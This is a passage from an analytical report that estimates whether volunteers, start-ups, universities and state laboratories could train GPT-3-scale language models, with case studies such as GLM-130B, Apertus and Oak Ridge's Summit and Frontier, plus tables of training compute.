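Worry about an AI race may help explain why the group did not try again. Many members cared about the dangers of advanced AI, and Black and colleagues considered whether releasing their model would speed up progress. They concluded that it would have little effect because the most ambitious companies already had better models, but warned that this argument depended on the circumstances of the release. A larger model might have been harder to justify. Still, neither of the group's two histories mentions a decision to hold back, and both describe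 more ordinary obstacles.

EleutherAI lost members in the months after the release. Leahy founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and others joined OpenAI or Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. EleutherAI calls the period an "identity crisis". Phang and colleagues write that volunteers often lost interest gradually, or delivered promised work late or not at all. Leahy and Biderman separately concluded that the group could not keep relying on unpaid volunteers. Leahy found that people would not do boring work without pay. Biderman saw that the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. Biderman reorganised EleutherAI as a non-profit institute with some paid staff.

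The volunteers had also lost their original reason for training large models. They had wanted researchers to be able to study a model like GPT-3, and by the end of 2022 researchers could download several models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, including one as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI turned to studying how models work and has kept its own training runs fairly small. In 2025 it helped train Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens of openly licensed text. The training took about 8.4e22 FLOP.

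The participant who commented on Cottier's summary may be right about what some members wanted, but the group could not have trained a 175-billion-parameter model on the machine it had. It is unknown whether CoreWeave would have supplied another 360 chips if the volunteers had pressed for them.

### MosaicML's half-million-dollar claim

MosaicML, a Californian start-up, sold software and computing time to companies that wanted to train their own models. In September 2022 it advertised training a model to GPT-3 quality for less than $500,000. That was about a quarter of what Meta's final run would have cost at rental prices.

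MosaicML based its claim on DeepMind's Chinchilla results. It proposed training a model with 30 billion parameters on 610 billion tokens, which takes 1.1e23 FLOP, and estimated that the run would cost about $450,000. It had measured how fast its software could train a model of that size but had not completed the run. The estimate excluded trial runs and staff.

The scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in 2024 suggests that this plan would have fallen slightly short of GPT-3, with a loss about 1 percent higher. By the same formula, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 1.1 trillion tokens to match GPT-3.

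MosaicML later trained almost exactly that model. MPT-30B, released in June 2023, has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 1.05 trillion tokens, using 1.9e23 FLOP. MosaicML reported that the model beat GPT-3's published scores on six of nine tests. At the speed and price the company had assumed in 2022, this longer run would cost about $775,000, and its later estimates were between $700,000 and $900,000. The claim about quality therefore held up reasonably well on tests that MosaicML chose, but the claimed price was too low by a factor of about 1.7.

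This still made a GPT-3-scale model affordable for firms much poorer than AI21 had been. Four days after releasing MPT-30B, MosaicML agreed to be bought by Databricks, a large data-software company, for $1.3 billion.

### Small firms since 2023

By 2026 several young companies had trained models with much more compute than GPT-3 used. The table includes only models that their developers trained from scratch, and for mixture-of-experts models it gives the number of parameters used on each token.

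| Model | Released | Developer | Parameters per token | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Nov 2023 | DeepSeek | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0e23 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | Jan 2025 | Mistral | 24 billion | about 8 trillion | 1.2e24 | 3.7 |
| Trinity Large | Jan 2026 | Arcee AI | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3e24 | 4.2 |

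DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large do not strictly meet Cottier's definition because they are mixture-of-experts models. But training such a model is no easier than training a dense one with the same compute, so they are equally good evidence of what their developers could do.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had few staff, but its ample supply of chips made it closer to a large lab than to a small firm from the beginning. It grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before DeepSeek existed. The company put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the cost of owning the cluster.

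Mistral, a French company, was small only briefly. Former researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded it in the spring of 2023, and it raised €105 million within weeks, before it had a product. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025. Its first model, with 7 billion parameters, would have needed 2.3 trillion training tokens to reach the GPT-3-scale threshold, but Mistral did not publish how many it used.

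Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, is the best recent parallel to AI21. It had raised roughly $50 million and reported spending about $20 million of it on the Trinity series, including salaries and smaller models. That share, about two-fifths, is at the top of the range estimated for AI21, but Arcee's final training compute was about four times AI21's. Arcee trained the largest model in about a month on 2,048 rented NVIDIA B300 chips. Prime Intellect, another start-up, provided the cluster, and a third, DatologyAI, prepared the training text.

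Arcee's earlier business was further training, which means adapting a model that someone else has trained. This is much cheaper than training from scratch, and the two are easy to confuse because the developer usually gives the adapted model a new name. Prime Intellect has done both. It trained INTELLECT-1 from scratch in 2024, with 10 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, or 6.0e22 FLOP. INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 are larger and much more capable, but INTELLECT-2 started from a model by Alibaba and INTELLECT-3 from one by the Chinese start-up Zhipu. Counting INTELLECT-3's 106 billion parameters as Prime Intellect's own achievement would credit the company with Zhipu's work.

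### Training without a cluster

INTELLECT-1 is below the threshold, but it matters for volunteers because Prime Intellect trained it on up to 112 H100s at sites on three continents, connected by the ordinary internet. Normally the chips in a training run exchange their results after every step, which requires expensive connections inside one building. Prime Intellect used a method from DeepMind in which each site trains its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites combine their changes. It also compressed those changes to a quarter of their size. Together, the two techniques reduced the data exchanged between sites by a factor of about 400.

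If this works at a larger scale, a group without a sponsor like CoreWeave could pool chips from many owners. In March 2026, Covenant-72B's developers reported training a dense 72-billion-parameter model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8e23 FLOP, about 1.5 times as much as GPT-3 and more than eight times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B.

Unlike EleutherAI's volunteers, the contributors who supplied servers full of data-centre chips were paid, in tokens issued by a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor. Payment gave them a reason to keep their machines running, a kind of commitment that EleutherAI struggled to get from its members, but it also made the project depend on the price of those tokens. A core team still designed the model and wrote the software.

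## Could a university do it without a company?

By the end of 2022, Tsinghua University in Beijing had come closer than any other university to training a GPT-3-scale model without a company. It released GLM-130B that August with a start-up, Zhipu.AI. Tsinghua's researchers designed the model, wrote the training program and ran it on chips that Zhipu lent them.

### How Tsinghua built GLM-130B

The GLM-130B project began in December 2021 at a brainstorming meeting of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2022) lists 18 authors, of whom 15 give only Tsinghua as their affiliation, two give only Zhipu and one gives both. Two students, Aohan Zeng and Xiao Liu, led the work, and the paper credits only them with running and monitoring the main training run. Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor, headed the project.

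GLM-130B learned by filling gaps in text, and unlike GPT-3 it could use the words on both sides of a gap. In 70 percent of its training passages the gap ran from a random point to the end, which makes the task much like GPT-3's. The other passages had several short gaps that together covered 15 percent of the text. About 5 percent of the training tokens came from exercises with instructions, such as summarising an article. The model still generates text one token at a time, so it fits Cottier's definition well enough.

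The team chose the model's size so that people with little hardware could run it. At two bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. OPT-175B and BLOOM need a server with twice as much memory. Zeng and colleagues later compressed the model to half a byte per parameter with almost no loss of accuracy, which let it run on four gaming graphics cards.

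The Tsinghua group first tried to train the model in January 2022, on a small number of donated chips, and soon realised they had badly underestimated the difficulty. More than 30 trial runs failed. Chips broke at random, the model used far more memory than expected, and the program could not resume properly from a saved copy. One run failed after a week because chips holding different layers had shuffled the training text differently, so the program checked the model's output against the wrong passages. A second Tsinghua group, which specialises in large computer systems, helped find many of the bugs.

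Other failures came from the model's size. Language models rescale the numbers that pass through each layer to keep them within bounds. Three standard ways of doing this did not work at 130 billion parameters, but a newly published method called DeepNorm did. It multiplies the signal that bypasses each layer by the square root of twice the number of layers, which is about 12 for GLM-130B's 70 layers, so that no single layer can change the signal much.

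The numbers in the attention step also grew too large for float16. BigScience had avoided this by using bfloat16, but the Tsinghua team kept float16 so that their model would run on older chips that lack bfloat16, and used 32 bits only for the sensitive part of the step. The last problem was in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. The corrections calculated for its parameters were often several orders of magnitude larger than those for other layers, and training tended to collapse a few steps after they spiked. Shrinking these corrections to a tenth of their size removed most of the spikes.

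The final run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022. It diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking the same corrections further helped each time. About halfway through, the team found it had been using the wrong set of instruction exercises and switched to the right one without restarting.

### Ninety-six chips or ninety-six servers?

Ding and Xiao estimate the model's training compute at 4.6e22 FLOP, less than half the threshold for a GPT-3-scale model. They say it was trained on 96 A100s for two months, but Zeng and colleagues describe 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips.

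The lower figure is almost exactly what 96 A100s would do in 60 days at 30 percent of their peak speed:

96 × 3.12e14 × 60 × 86,400 × 0.3 = 4.7e22 FLOP

So Ding and Xiao almost certainly counted servers as chips. Multiplying their figure by eight gives 3.7e23.

The token count gives a similar answer. GLM-130B was trained on 400 billion tokens, roughly half English and half Chinese. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that required 6 × 130 billion × 400 billion, or 3.1e23 FLOP. Ninety-six chips running at full speed for 60 days could have done only 1.6e23 FLOP.

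The corrected chip estimate is 18 percent higher than the token estimate, and downtime can explain the gap. Zeng and colleagues report a utilisation of 32.5 percent, not counting repeated forward passes. At that rate, 768 chips would need 46 days to perform 3.1e23 FLOP. The run took 58 days, which leaves 12 for broken hardware, restarts and a slower start. The token count is the better basis for estimating GLM-130B's training compute, which comes out practically equal to GPT-3's.

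### Was Zhipu an outside sponsor?

Tsinghua's team spent four months looking for chips. Zeng and colleagues write that no organisation wanted to sponsor such a large project and then give the model away. By March 2022 the team was trying out whatever machines it could get access to. It adapted its program to run on NVIDIA's chips, Huawei's Ascend 910, the Sunway supercomputer and chips from the Chinese maker Hygon. Zhipu offered its 96 servers on 26 April, and training began ten days later.

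Two months on 768 A100s would have cost between $2.0 million and $3.2 million at the Google prices used earlier for EleutherAI's cluster. Buying such a cluster would have cost about $24 million, estimated the same way as the $30 million for Meta's. Zhipu also sent staff to help test the finished model and build a demonstration website.

Zhipu had closer ties to the project than its sponsorship alone suggests. The company had grown out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in 2019, and three of GLM-130B's main developers, including both student leaders, did part of the work as interns at Zhipu. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, was one of the project's technical advisers. Zhipu also had a commercial interest in the result, since it went on to build its own products on the GLM design.

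Tang's third affiliation was with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where he held a senior academic post and led the WuDao programme. Zeng and colleagues describe the WuDao model with 1.75 trillion parameters as a mixture of 480 experts that "we built last year". Ding and Xiao list BAAI as a co-developer of GLM-130B. The GLM-130B paper's list of contributions does not mention BAAI, but nearly half of the training text came from a collection that BAAI had published. Most of the rest came from EleutherAI's Pile.

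Much the same people could work as professors, found a company and run a state programme, so it would be misleading to count the university, the company and the academy as three independent partners. These people drew on whichever of the three had what they needed, and in 2022 only the company had enough suitable chips to spare.

GLM-130B fits Cottier's claim that a well-funded company was always involved, but it shows that a university group could do nearly all of the research and engineering. If a state computing centre had lent the same servers, the team would probably have trained the same model at a slightly different time.

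### What held other universities back

Few academics could have started even the trial runs. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 what computing they could use for a project. Researchers could typically use four chips for a few days. The better-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days.

Four A100s running for a week at 40 percent utilisation perform 3.0e20 FLOP, about 1/330 of the GPT-3-scale threshold. A researcher with sole use of eight A100s would need a little over three years to reach it. Eight H100s, which only a tenth of the respondents could use at all, would take a year.

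Most of the researchers surveyed could not rent computing power instead, because 85 percent had no budget for cloud services. Universities prefer to buy servers, which can be much cheaper. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years. But 41 percent of those surveyed said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers, which rules out training a model of GPT-3's size, however long the researcher is willing to wait. Only 17 percent said they trained language models or similar systems from scratch, and those systems had fewer than a billion parameters.

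The survey's sample was small. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and about 60 percent were doctoral students, who may not know how much computing a department could assemble by pooling its resources. The survey also came two years after GLM-130B. But academics are unlikely to have had more computing in 2022 than in 2024, and even a tenfold error would not close the gap.

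A Swiss respondent said that all of Switzerland's universities would soon share 1,000 H100s, but Khandelwal and colleagues checked and found that the number was 10,000.

A university also needs engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together for months, and departments seldom employ them. Tsinghua was lucky to have its own group of systems researchers. Academic career incentives are another obstacle, though there is less evidence about how much they matter. Running many small experiments is safer for a doctoral student's career, because a student who spends eight months on one training run, as GLM-130B's leaders did, may end up as one of 18 authors on a single paper, or with nothing if the run fails.

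### Later models from universities and non-profits

Cottier's conclusion was about the two years after GPT-3. If it reflected a lasting limit on academics, later models should also have needed a company. The table lists models that universities or non-profit institutes trained from scratch in projects they led, with training compute estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Public since | Led by | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Main funder |
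|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Feb 2024 | Ai2 | 6.9 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.0e23 | A100s; AMD chips in a Finnish public supercomputer | Ai2, with donated computing |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | MBZUAI and Petuum | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5e23 | 480 A100s | Abu Dhabi, through MBZUAI |
| OLMo 2 13B | Nov 2024 | Ai2 | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 3.9e23 | H100s | Ai2 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Dec 2024 | National Institute of Informatics, Tokyo | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2e24 | rented H100s | Japanese government |
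| OLMo 2 32B | Mar 2025 | Ai2 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2e24 | H100s in Google's cloud | Ai2 |
| Marin 8B | May 2025 | Stanford University | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 6.1e23 | Google TPUs | Google, which donated the chip time |
| Apertus 70B | Sep 2025 | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3e24 | up to 4,096 GH200s | Swiss government |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | Oct 2026 | National Institute of Informatics, Tokyo | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.0e23 | H200s in a national computing centre | Japanese government |

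Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded and funded. Its OLMo 7B appears to be the first model past 1e23 FLOP with no company in its core team, excluding government institutes' models, but it exceeds that threshold by only about 2 percent. The first university model past the threshold was probably YuLan, which Renmin University of China described in June 2024. It has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, using 1.2e23 FLOP.

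The first university model trained with more than 3e23 FLOP, roughly GPT-3's compute, is harder to name because several candidates had some company involvement. The earliest was K2-65B, which *LLM360 K2* (2025) presents as an open model that a team called LLM360 built from scratch. MBZUAI, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi that teaches only AI and related subjects, released it with Petuum, an American company founded by Eric Xing, who was by then the university's president. Tsinghua had much the same arrangement, with a professor on both sides of the partnership.

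LLM-jp is also a difficult case. *LLM-jp* (2024) calls it a cross-organizational project, and company staff work on it alongside academics from many universities. The National Institute of Informatics, a research institute that Japan's universities share, published a preview of the 172-billion-parameter model in September 2024, after a third of its training. Training had used about 7e23 FLOP by then. If the company staff are counted as helpers, LLM-jp should come first.

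Otherwise, the first is Ai2's OLMo 2 13B, from November 2024. It shows that a team does not need a commercial purpose, but few universities could copy Ai2, a non-profit with a rich founder's money and a large permanent staff of engineers. The first model from a university was Stanford's Marin 8B, in May 2025. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model followed that autumn, trained with about 1.2e24 FLOP. Google lent the chips for both through the research programme that had once supplied EleutherAI's volunteers.

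Whether Stanford's Marin is an exception to Cottier's claim depends on whether a sponsor counts as a collaborator. If Zhipu's loan made GLM-130B a collaboration with a company, then Marin is a collaboration with Google. Apertus, released in September 2025, is the first clear case in which neither the core team nor the chips came from a company.

### How the Japanese and Emirati projects grew

Japan's academic models were well below the threshold until 2024. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) lists an LLM-jp model trained on 260 billion tokens and Fugaku-LLM, trained on 400 billion, both with 13 billion parameters. These figures work out to 2.0e22 and 3.1e22 FLOP, respectively. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the Tokyo Institute of Technology led the Fugaku-LLM project, the state research institute RIKEN handled the training across many processors, and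 the advertising and games company CyberAgent supplied Japanese text.

LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model was about a hundredfold jump from its earlier one. *Dango* (2026), a study of how language models learn a second language, confirms the 2.1 trillion tokens planned for the llm-jp-3 series.

LLM-jp, a mainly academic project, then went back to smaller models and trained them on more text. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion per token, each trained on nearly 12 trillion tokens. To choose the mix of training text, the project first ran 13 experiments, each training a model with 7.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Each experiment took 1.8e22 FLOP, and together they took 2.4e23, more than twice the GPT-3-scale threshold.

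MBZUAI's models grew in a similar way, and the university has since moved the work to its Institute of Foundation Models. *K2-V2* (2025) introduced a second model, with 70 billion parameters. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the third generation, K2 Horizon, has six models, including a dense one with 32 billion parameters trained on 21.9 trillion tokens. Training it took 4.2e24 FLOP, 13 times as much as GPT-3. The largest of the six is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters.

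These models are far better than GPT-3, as expected from their compute and later methods. On the MMLU exam, where GPT-3 scored at most 44 percent, *K2-V2* reports 74.3 percent for its model after the main phase of training and 75.2 for Ai2's Olmo 3 32B. The academics are still behind companies that publish their weights. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is older than both models, scored 86.1.

They also depend on companies for tools. Liu and colleagues refused to use text from OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models or from Meta's Llama, because the terms of use might restrict what others could do with LLM-jp-4. They did use Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to grade 450,000 web pages for educational value, and OpenAI's freely licensed gpt-oss-120b to select and rewrite pages about mathematics. They trained the model with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Anyone can download these tools, so the companies that made them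 have no say in the project, but a university would find the task much harder if it had to invent them all itself.

### Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and three leaders, all from one or both of Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne. The only company among the affiliations is a law firm, where two advisers work.

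The team trained the model on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Khandelwal's Swiss respondent was waiting for these chips. ETH Zurich runs the centre, so the university operated the machine itself, though the federal government pays for it. At its peak, the run used about a thousand times as many chips as the typical academic in the survey could get.

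Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training took 6.74e24 FLOP, 21 times as much as GPT-3. The rule of six gives a slightly lower figure, 6.3e24. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours. This fits the speed they measured on 4,096 chips, which was 723 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million chip-hours. Utilisation was about a third, close to what Meta achieved with OPT-175B on a quarter as many chips.

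The supercomputing centre's engineers had to fix many problems before the run reached that speed. A fault in the chips' driver software flooded some processors with interruptions, and a bug in the Linux operating system crashed whole servers. Linux also treated the chips' fast memory as ordinary memory and put its own files there. Slow storage further delayed the run until the team moved its data to faster disks. Hardware failed every few hours, so the program saved its progress every 250 steps, or roughly every 24 minutes at full speed.

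Fourteen of the contributors worked at the centre on public salaries, and they did for Apertus what Hugging Face's engineers had done for BLOOM. The centre also gave the team a separate part of the machine with its own settings, spare servers and long time slots, which ordinary users of a shared supercomputer do not get. Suppliers helped with some of the faults, as they would for any large customer.

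Apertus may also offer a way around the problem of academic careers, because students could work on the shared model and still publish research under their own names. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 20 related papers on parts of the project, such as the training algorithm, web page filtering and the model's tendency to memorise text.

A university can train a GPT-3-scale model without a company. ETH Zurich and EPFL did it, using 20 times as much compute as GPT-3 took. They could do so because a government had bought one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers and let them use over a third of its chips at once.

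### The 10 percent forecast

In December 2022, Cottier estimated a 10 percent chance that a Western state agency would provide $10 million or more to an academic AI group to train a large language model within five years. He said this was an intuition based on one example, the French grant of about $3 million in computing time for BLOOM. The forecast runs until December 2027, but two cases already come close enough to its terms to assess.

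| Cottier's condition | Swiss AI Initiative | US award to Ai2 |
|---|---|---|
| A Western state agency | Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, which ETH Zurich runs | National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| At least $10 million | about 6 million chip-hours for one model | $75 million over five years |
| An academic AI group | ETH Zurich and EPFL | a non-profit, with four universities as partners |
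| To train a large language model | yes | yes, as part of open models for science |

The Swiss AI Initiative is the programme behind Apertus. Its grant consisted of computing time, so the amount depends on the price of a chip-hour. At the $2 to $3 assumed earlier for an H100 in 2025, which is a similar chip, the main run was worth $12 million to $18 million. It was worth more than $10 million at any price above $1.67. The time may have cost the centre less to provide, but Cottier's example was also a computing grant valued at rental prices, so it is fair to value this one the same way. The centre awkwardly belongs to one of the two universities it supported, but that seems a technicality because the federal government funds both.

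The American award has the opposite weakness. In August 2025 the NSF promised Ai2 $75 million to build open AI models for scientists, and NVIDIA added $77 million in equipment and support. The agency and the amount clearly meet the terms, but Ai2 is not a university, and the models are meant to handle images and data as well as text. However, Ai2 mainly builds language models, and the project's leader, Noah Smith, is also a professor at the University of Washington, one of the project's four partners.

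On a strict reading, the Swiss case could be rejected because no cash was paid, and the American one because Ai2 is not academic enough. But the Swiss case meets the terms in substance, and what Cottier thought unlikely happened in less than three years. Japan's support for LLM-jp and Abu Dhabi's for MBZUAI do not count, because neither Japan nor the UAE is Western in the usual sense, but they are also examples of governments supporting this kind of work.

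The 10 percent forecast turned out to be wrong, but it may have been reasonable at the time. Cottier published it only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made language models a concern for governments. Liu and colleagues justify LLM-jp-4 partly by the risk that a country relying on a few foreign developers will be unable to meet its own needs. That worry gives a state a reason to pay for a model even when better ones are free to download, but few states had that worry in 2022.

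## Could a state laboratory have done it in-house?

No state laboratory appears to have trained a GPT-3-scale model in-house by the end of 2022, although the American and Chinese governments both owned machines with enough raw speed to do it in days. Cottier thought such laboratories may have been capable of it. He also thought, with high uncertainty, that states preferred sponsoring such projects to running them.

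His reasons mostly concerned hiring. He thought government laboratories attract fewer top AI researchers than the leading companies because they offer less pay, prestige and research freedom, and have more bureaucracy. He was uncertain because an intelligence agency with its own model would probably not announce it.

### What Summit could have done

Summit, a supercomputer at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the fastest in the world when OpenAI published GPT-3. It had 4,608 nodes (servers) with six V100s each, according to *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy* (2020). That makes 27,648 chips of the type OpenAI had used. At 125 teraFLOP/s each and 30 percent utilisation, the sum is short:

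27,648 × 1.25e14 × 0.3 = 1.04e18 operations a second

3.14e23 / 1.04e18 = 303,000 seconds, or 3.5 days

At the 20 percent that OpenAI achieved, the run would take 5.3 days. Either way, it would use little more than 1 percent of the machine's year. The speed was realistic, because *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019) had already reported training a neural network on Summit at more than 1e18 operations a second. But that network was small enough for every chip to hold a full copy, and GPT-3 is too large for that.

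*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training a model of GPT-3's size takes at least 2.45 terabytes of memory. A Summit chip has 16 gigabytes, so one copy of the model would fill at least 26 nodes, and Summit could hold at most 177 copies. OpenAI adjusted GPT-3's parameters after every 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens. Split among 177 copies, that is only about nine passages per copy between adjustments.

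If each of the 26 nodes holds a slice of the layers and passes its results to the next, the last node is idle until the first passage reaches it, and the first node is idle once the last passage has left. Dash and colleagues give the ratio of idle time to working time in the simplest schedule as (stages − 1) / passages. With 26 stages and 9 passages, the ratio is 25/9, so the nodes would be idle for almost three-quarters of the run.

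Processing more passages between adjustments would keep the nodes busy, but beyond some point the model learns less from each token. Using fewer nodes is more practical. On 512 nodes, a ninth of Summit, each copy would get about 80 passages, and the idle share would fall to about a quarter. At 30 percent utilisation the run would take 32 days, about as long as the computation for Meta's OPT-175B. Summit could therefore have trained GPT-3 in about a month, but not in half a week by using the whole machine.

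### Why Summit did not produce a GPT-3

Oak Ridge's staff could not decide on their own to use a month of Summit's time to train a language model. Summit was for open science, and researchers applied for time through peer-reviewed proposals. The main programme, INCITE, awards time once a year. Someone who read the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and applied at once would have started in January 2021 at the earliest, and only after persuading reviewers that a large language model deserved the time more than a climate or fusion simulation.

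The allocation process could deliver a large block of time for language modelling when the purpose was scientific. *ProtTrans* (2020) describes how a team led from Munich reserved 936 of Summit's nodes in 2020 to train models on protein sequences. That was a fifth of the machine, enough to do GPT-3's computation in 17 days at 30 percent utilisation. The system works much the same way today. Argonne, another national laboratory, supported a 2026 project on training models across several of the government's supercomputers, and *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026) acknowledges a competitive award of computer time.

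Software was a second obstacle. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team trained general language models on Summit in 2023. Summit's IBM processors use a different instruction set from most modern chips. The last version of PyTorch, the standard training software, to support them officially was already old, so the team had to build PyTorch from source. The V100s cannot use bfloat16, the number format that had kept BLOOM's training stable, so the team used float16 with a lower learning rate. Slow connections between nodes and the need to share the machine with other users limited the largest run to 512 nodes.

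That run produced a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. Training took 4.2e22 FLOP, less than half the GPT-3-scale threshold. The model scored 4.1 points below Meta's Llama model of the same size on HELM, and Weber and colleagues suspect that the number format was partly responsible. The state sponsored the run on its own laboratory's machine, but outsiders built the model. Weber and colleagues worked for the start-up Together AI, for universities and for EleutherAI, and none of them lists Oak Ridge as an affiliation.

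Training text was a smaller problem. From January 2021, a laboratory could have downloaded EleutherAI's Pile, which held enough English text to train a copy of GPT-3 if some of it was repeated during training. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has said, however, that private companies held most of the vast datasets needed for such models.

That leaves staff and mission, and Oak Ridge's later work helps to separate them.

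### A recipe without a model

Frontier, Summit's successor, has about 75,000 AMD processors (counting each half of a double chip as one). In 2023 Dash and colleagues (seven people at Oak Ridge and one in Paris) worked out how to train models with 175 billion and one trillion parameters on Frontier.

The free training software was written for NVIDIA chips. The laboratory's researchers converted its NVIDIA-specific code to AMD's equivalent, compiled in advance the parts that are normally compiled during a run, and got AMD's developers to help with missing libraries. Then they used an automatic search to look for the best way to split the model. Each trial ran for up to 20 minutes on 12 or 16 nodes, and many ran out of memory. For the model of GPT-3's size, they settled on splitting each layer among four processors and dividing the layers into 16 stages.

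The result was 69.2 teraFLOP/s per processor, or 36 percent of peak, the same share that Meta got with OPT-175B. They tested the recipe on up to 1,024 processors. At that speed, GPT-3's full training compute would take:

3.14e23 / (1,024 × 6.92e13) = 4.4 million seconds, or 51 days

If the measured speed includes repeated forward passes, the time rises to 68 days. In either case, Oak Ridge could have trained a GPT-3 equivalent in about two months on 1.4 percent of Frontier.

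Oak Ridge chose not to. Dash and colleagues write that they aimed to understand the machine's performance, not to train the models to completion, and they ran the trillion-parameter model for just ten steps. A related study, *Evaluation of pre-training large language models on leadership-class supercomputers*, warns that training such models can be prohibitively expensive even for well-funded government laboratories. That is hard to reconcile with a training run that would take 1.4 percent of one machine for two months, unless the main obstacle is the other research the laboratory would have to turn away.

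Oak Ridge did train smaller models itself. *FORGE* (Yin, Dash and colleagues, 2023) describes a series built entirely by four of the laboratory's staff. The largest has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 257 billion tokens of scientific articles, which comes to 4.0e22 FLOP. At the speed their colleagues measured for a model of similar size, 1,024 processors would take about six days to do this training and another nine to pass the GPT-3-scale threshold. The team would also have needed another 384 billion tokens, and it had already used more than 200 million articles.

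Other Oak Ridge work followed the same priorities. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) introduced models for materials science. The computing centre also turned FORGE into a program for stress-testing supercomputers, described in OLCF's *FORGE*. These projects fit the laboratory's job, which is science and scientific computing. Its engineers had little reason to build a general-purpose model for writing English when several companies already sold one.

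Their success in 2023 does not prove they could have done the same in 2021. They started from free software by NVIDIA and Microsoft and used published designs, and *FORGE* acknowledges advice from two EleutherAI members. Most of that help existed by mid-2021, but experience of training at this scale was still rare.

### State laboratories that trained their own models

State laboratories in several countries have tried since 2022. The table uses the rule of six for training compute.

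| Model | Public since | State body | Compute (FLOP) | Who did the work | In-house? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 2.4e23 | institute and LightOn staff | partly |
| InternLM 104B | June 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1.0e24 | laboratory, SenseTime, three universities | partly |
| PengCheng Mind 200B | 2023 | Peng Cheng Laboratory | probably above 1e23 | laboratory; Huawei's share unclear | probably |
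| Falcon-180B | Sep 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute | 3.8e24 | institute and LightOn staff | partly |
| Aquila2-34B | Oct 2023 | BAAI, Beijing | about 4e23 | BAAI staff | yes |
| FORGE 26B | Nov 2023 | Oak Ridge | 4.0e22 | Oak Ridge staff | yes, but below 1e23 |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | Technology Innovation Institute | 3.6e23 | institute staff | yes |
| Salamandra 7B | Oct 2024 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 6.0e23 | centre staff | yes |
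| ALIA-40B | Jan 2025 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 2.3e24 | centre staff | yes |
| AuroraGPT 7B | 2025 | Argonne | about 8e22 | mainly Argonne staff | yes, but below 1e23 |
| GPT-NL | in training in 2025 | three Dutch public bodies | not known | the three bodies | yes |

Falcon is the best-known case and one of the least clear. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, began training Falcon-40B in December 2022 on 384 A100s rented from Amazon. For Falcon-180B, which took 12 times as much compute as GPT-3, it rented up to 4,096 A100s and used about 7 million chip-hours. These would cost $13 million at the one-year price of $1.85 per chip-hour used earlier.

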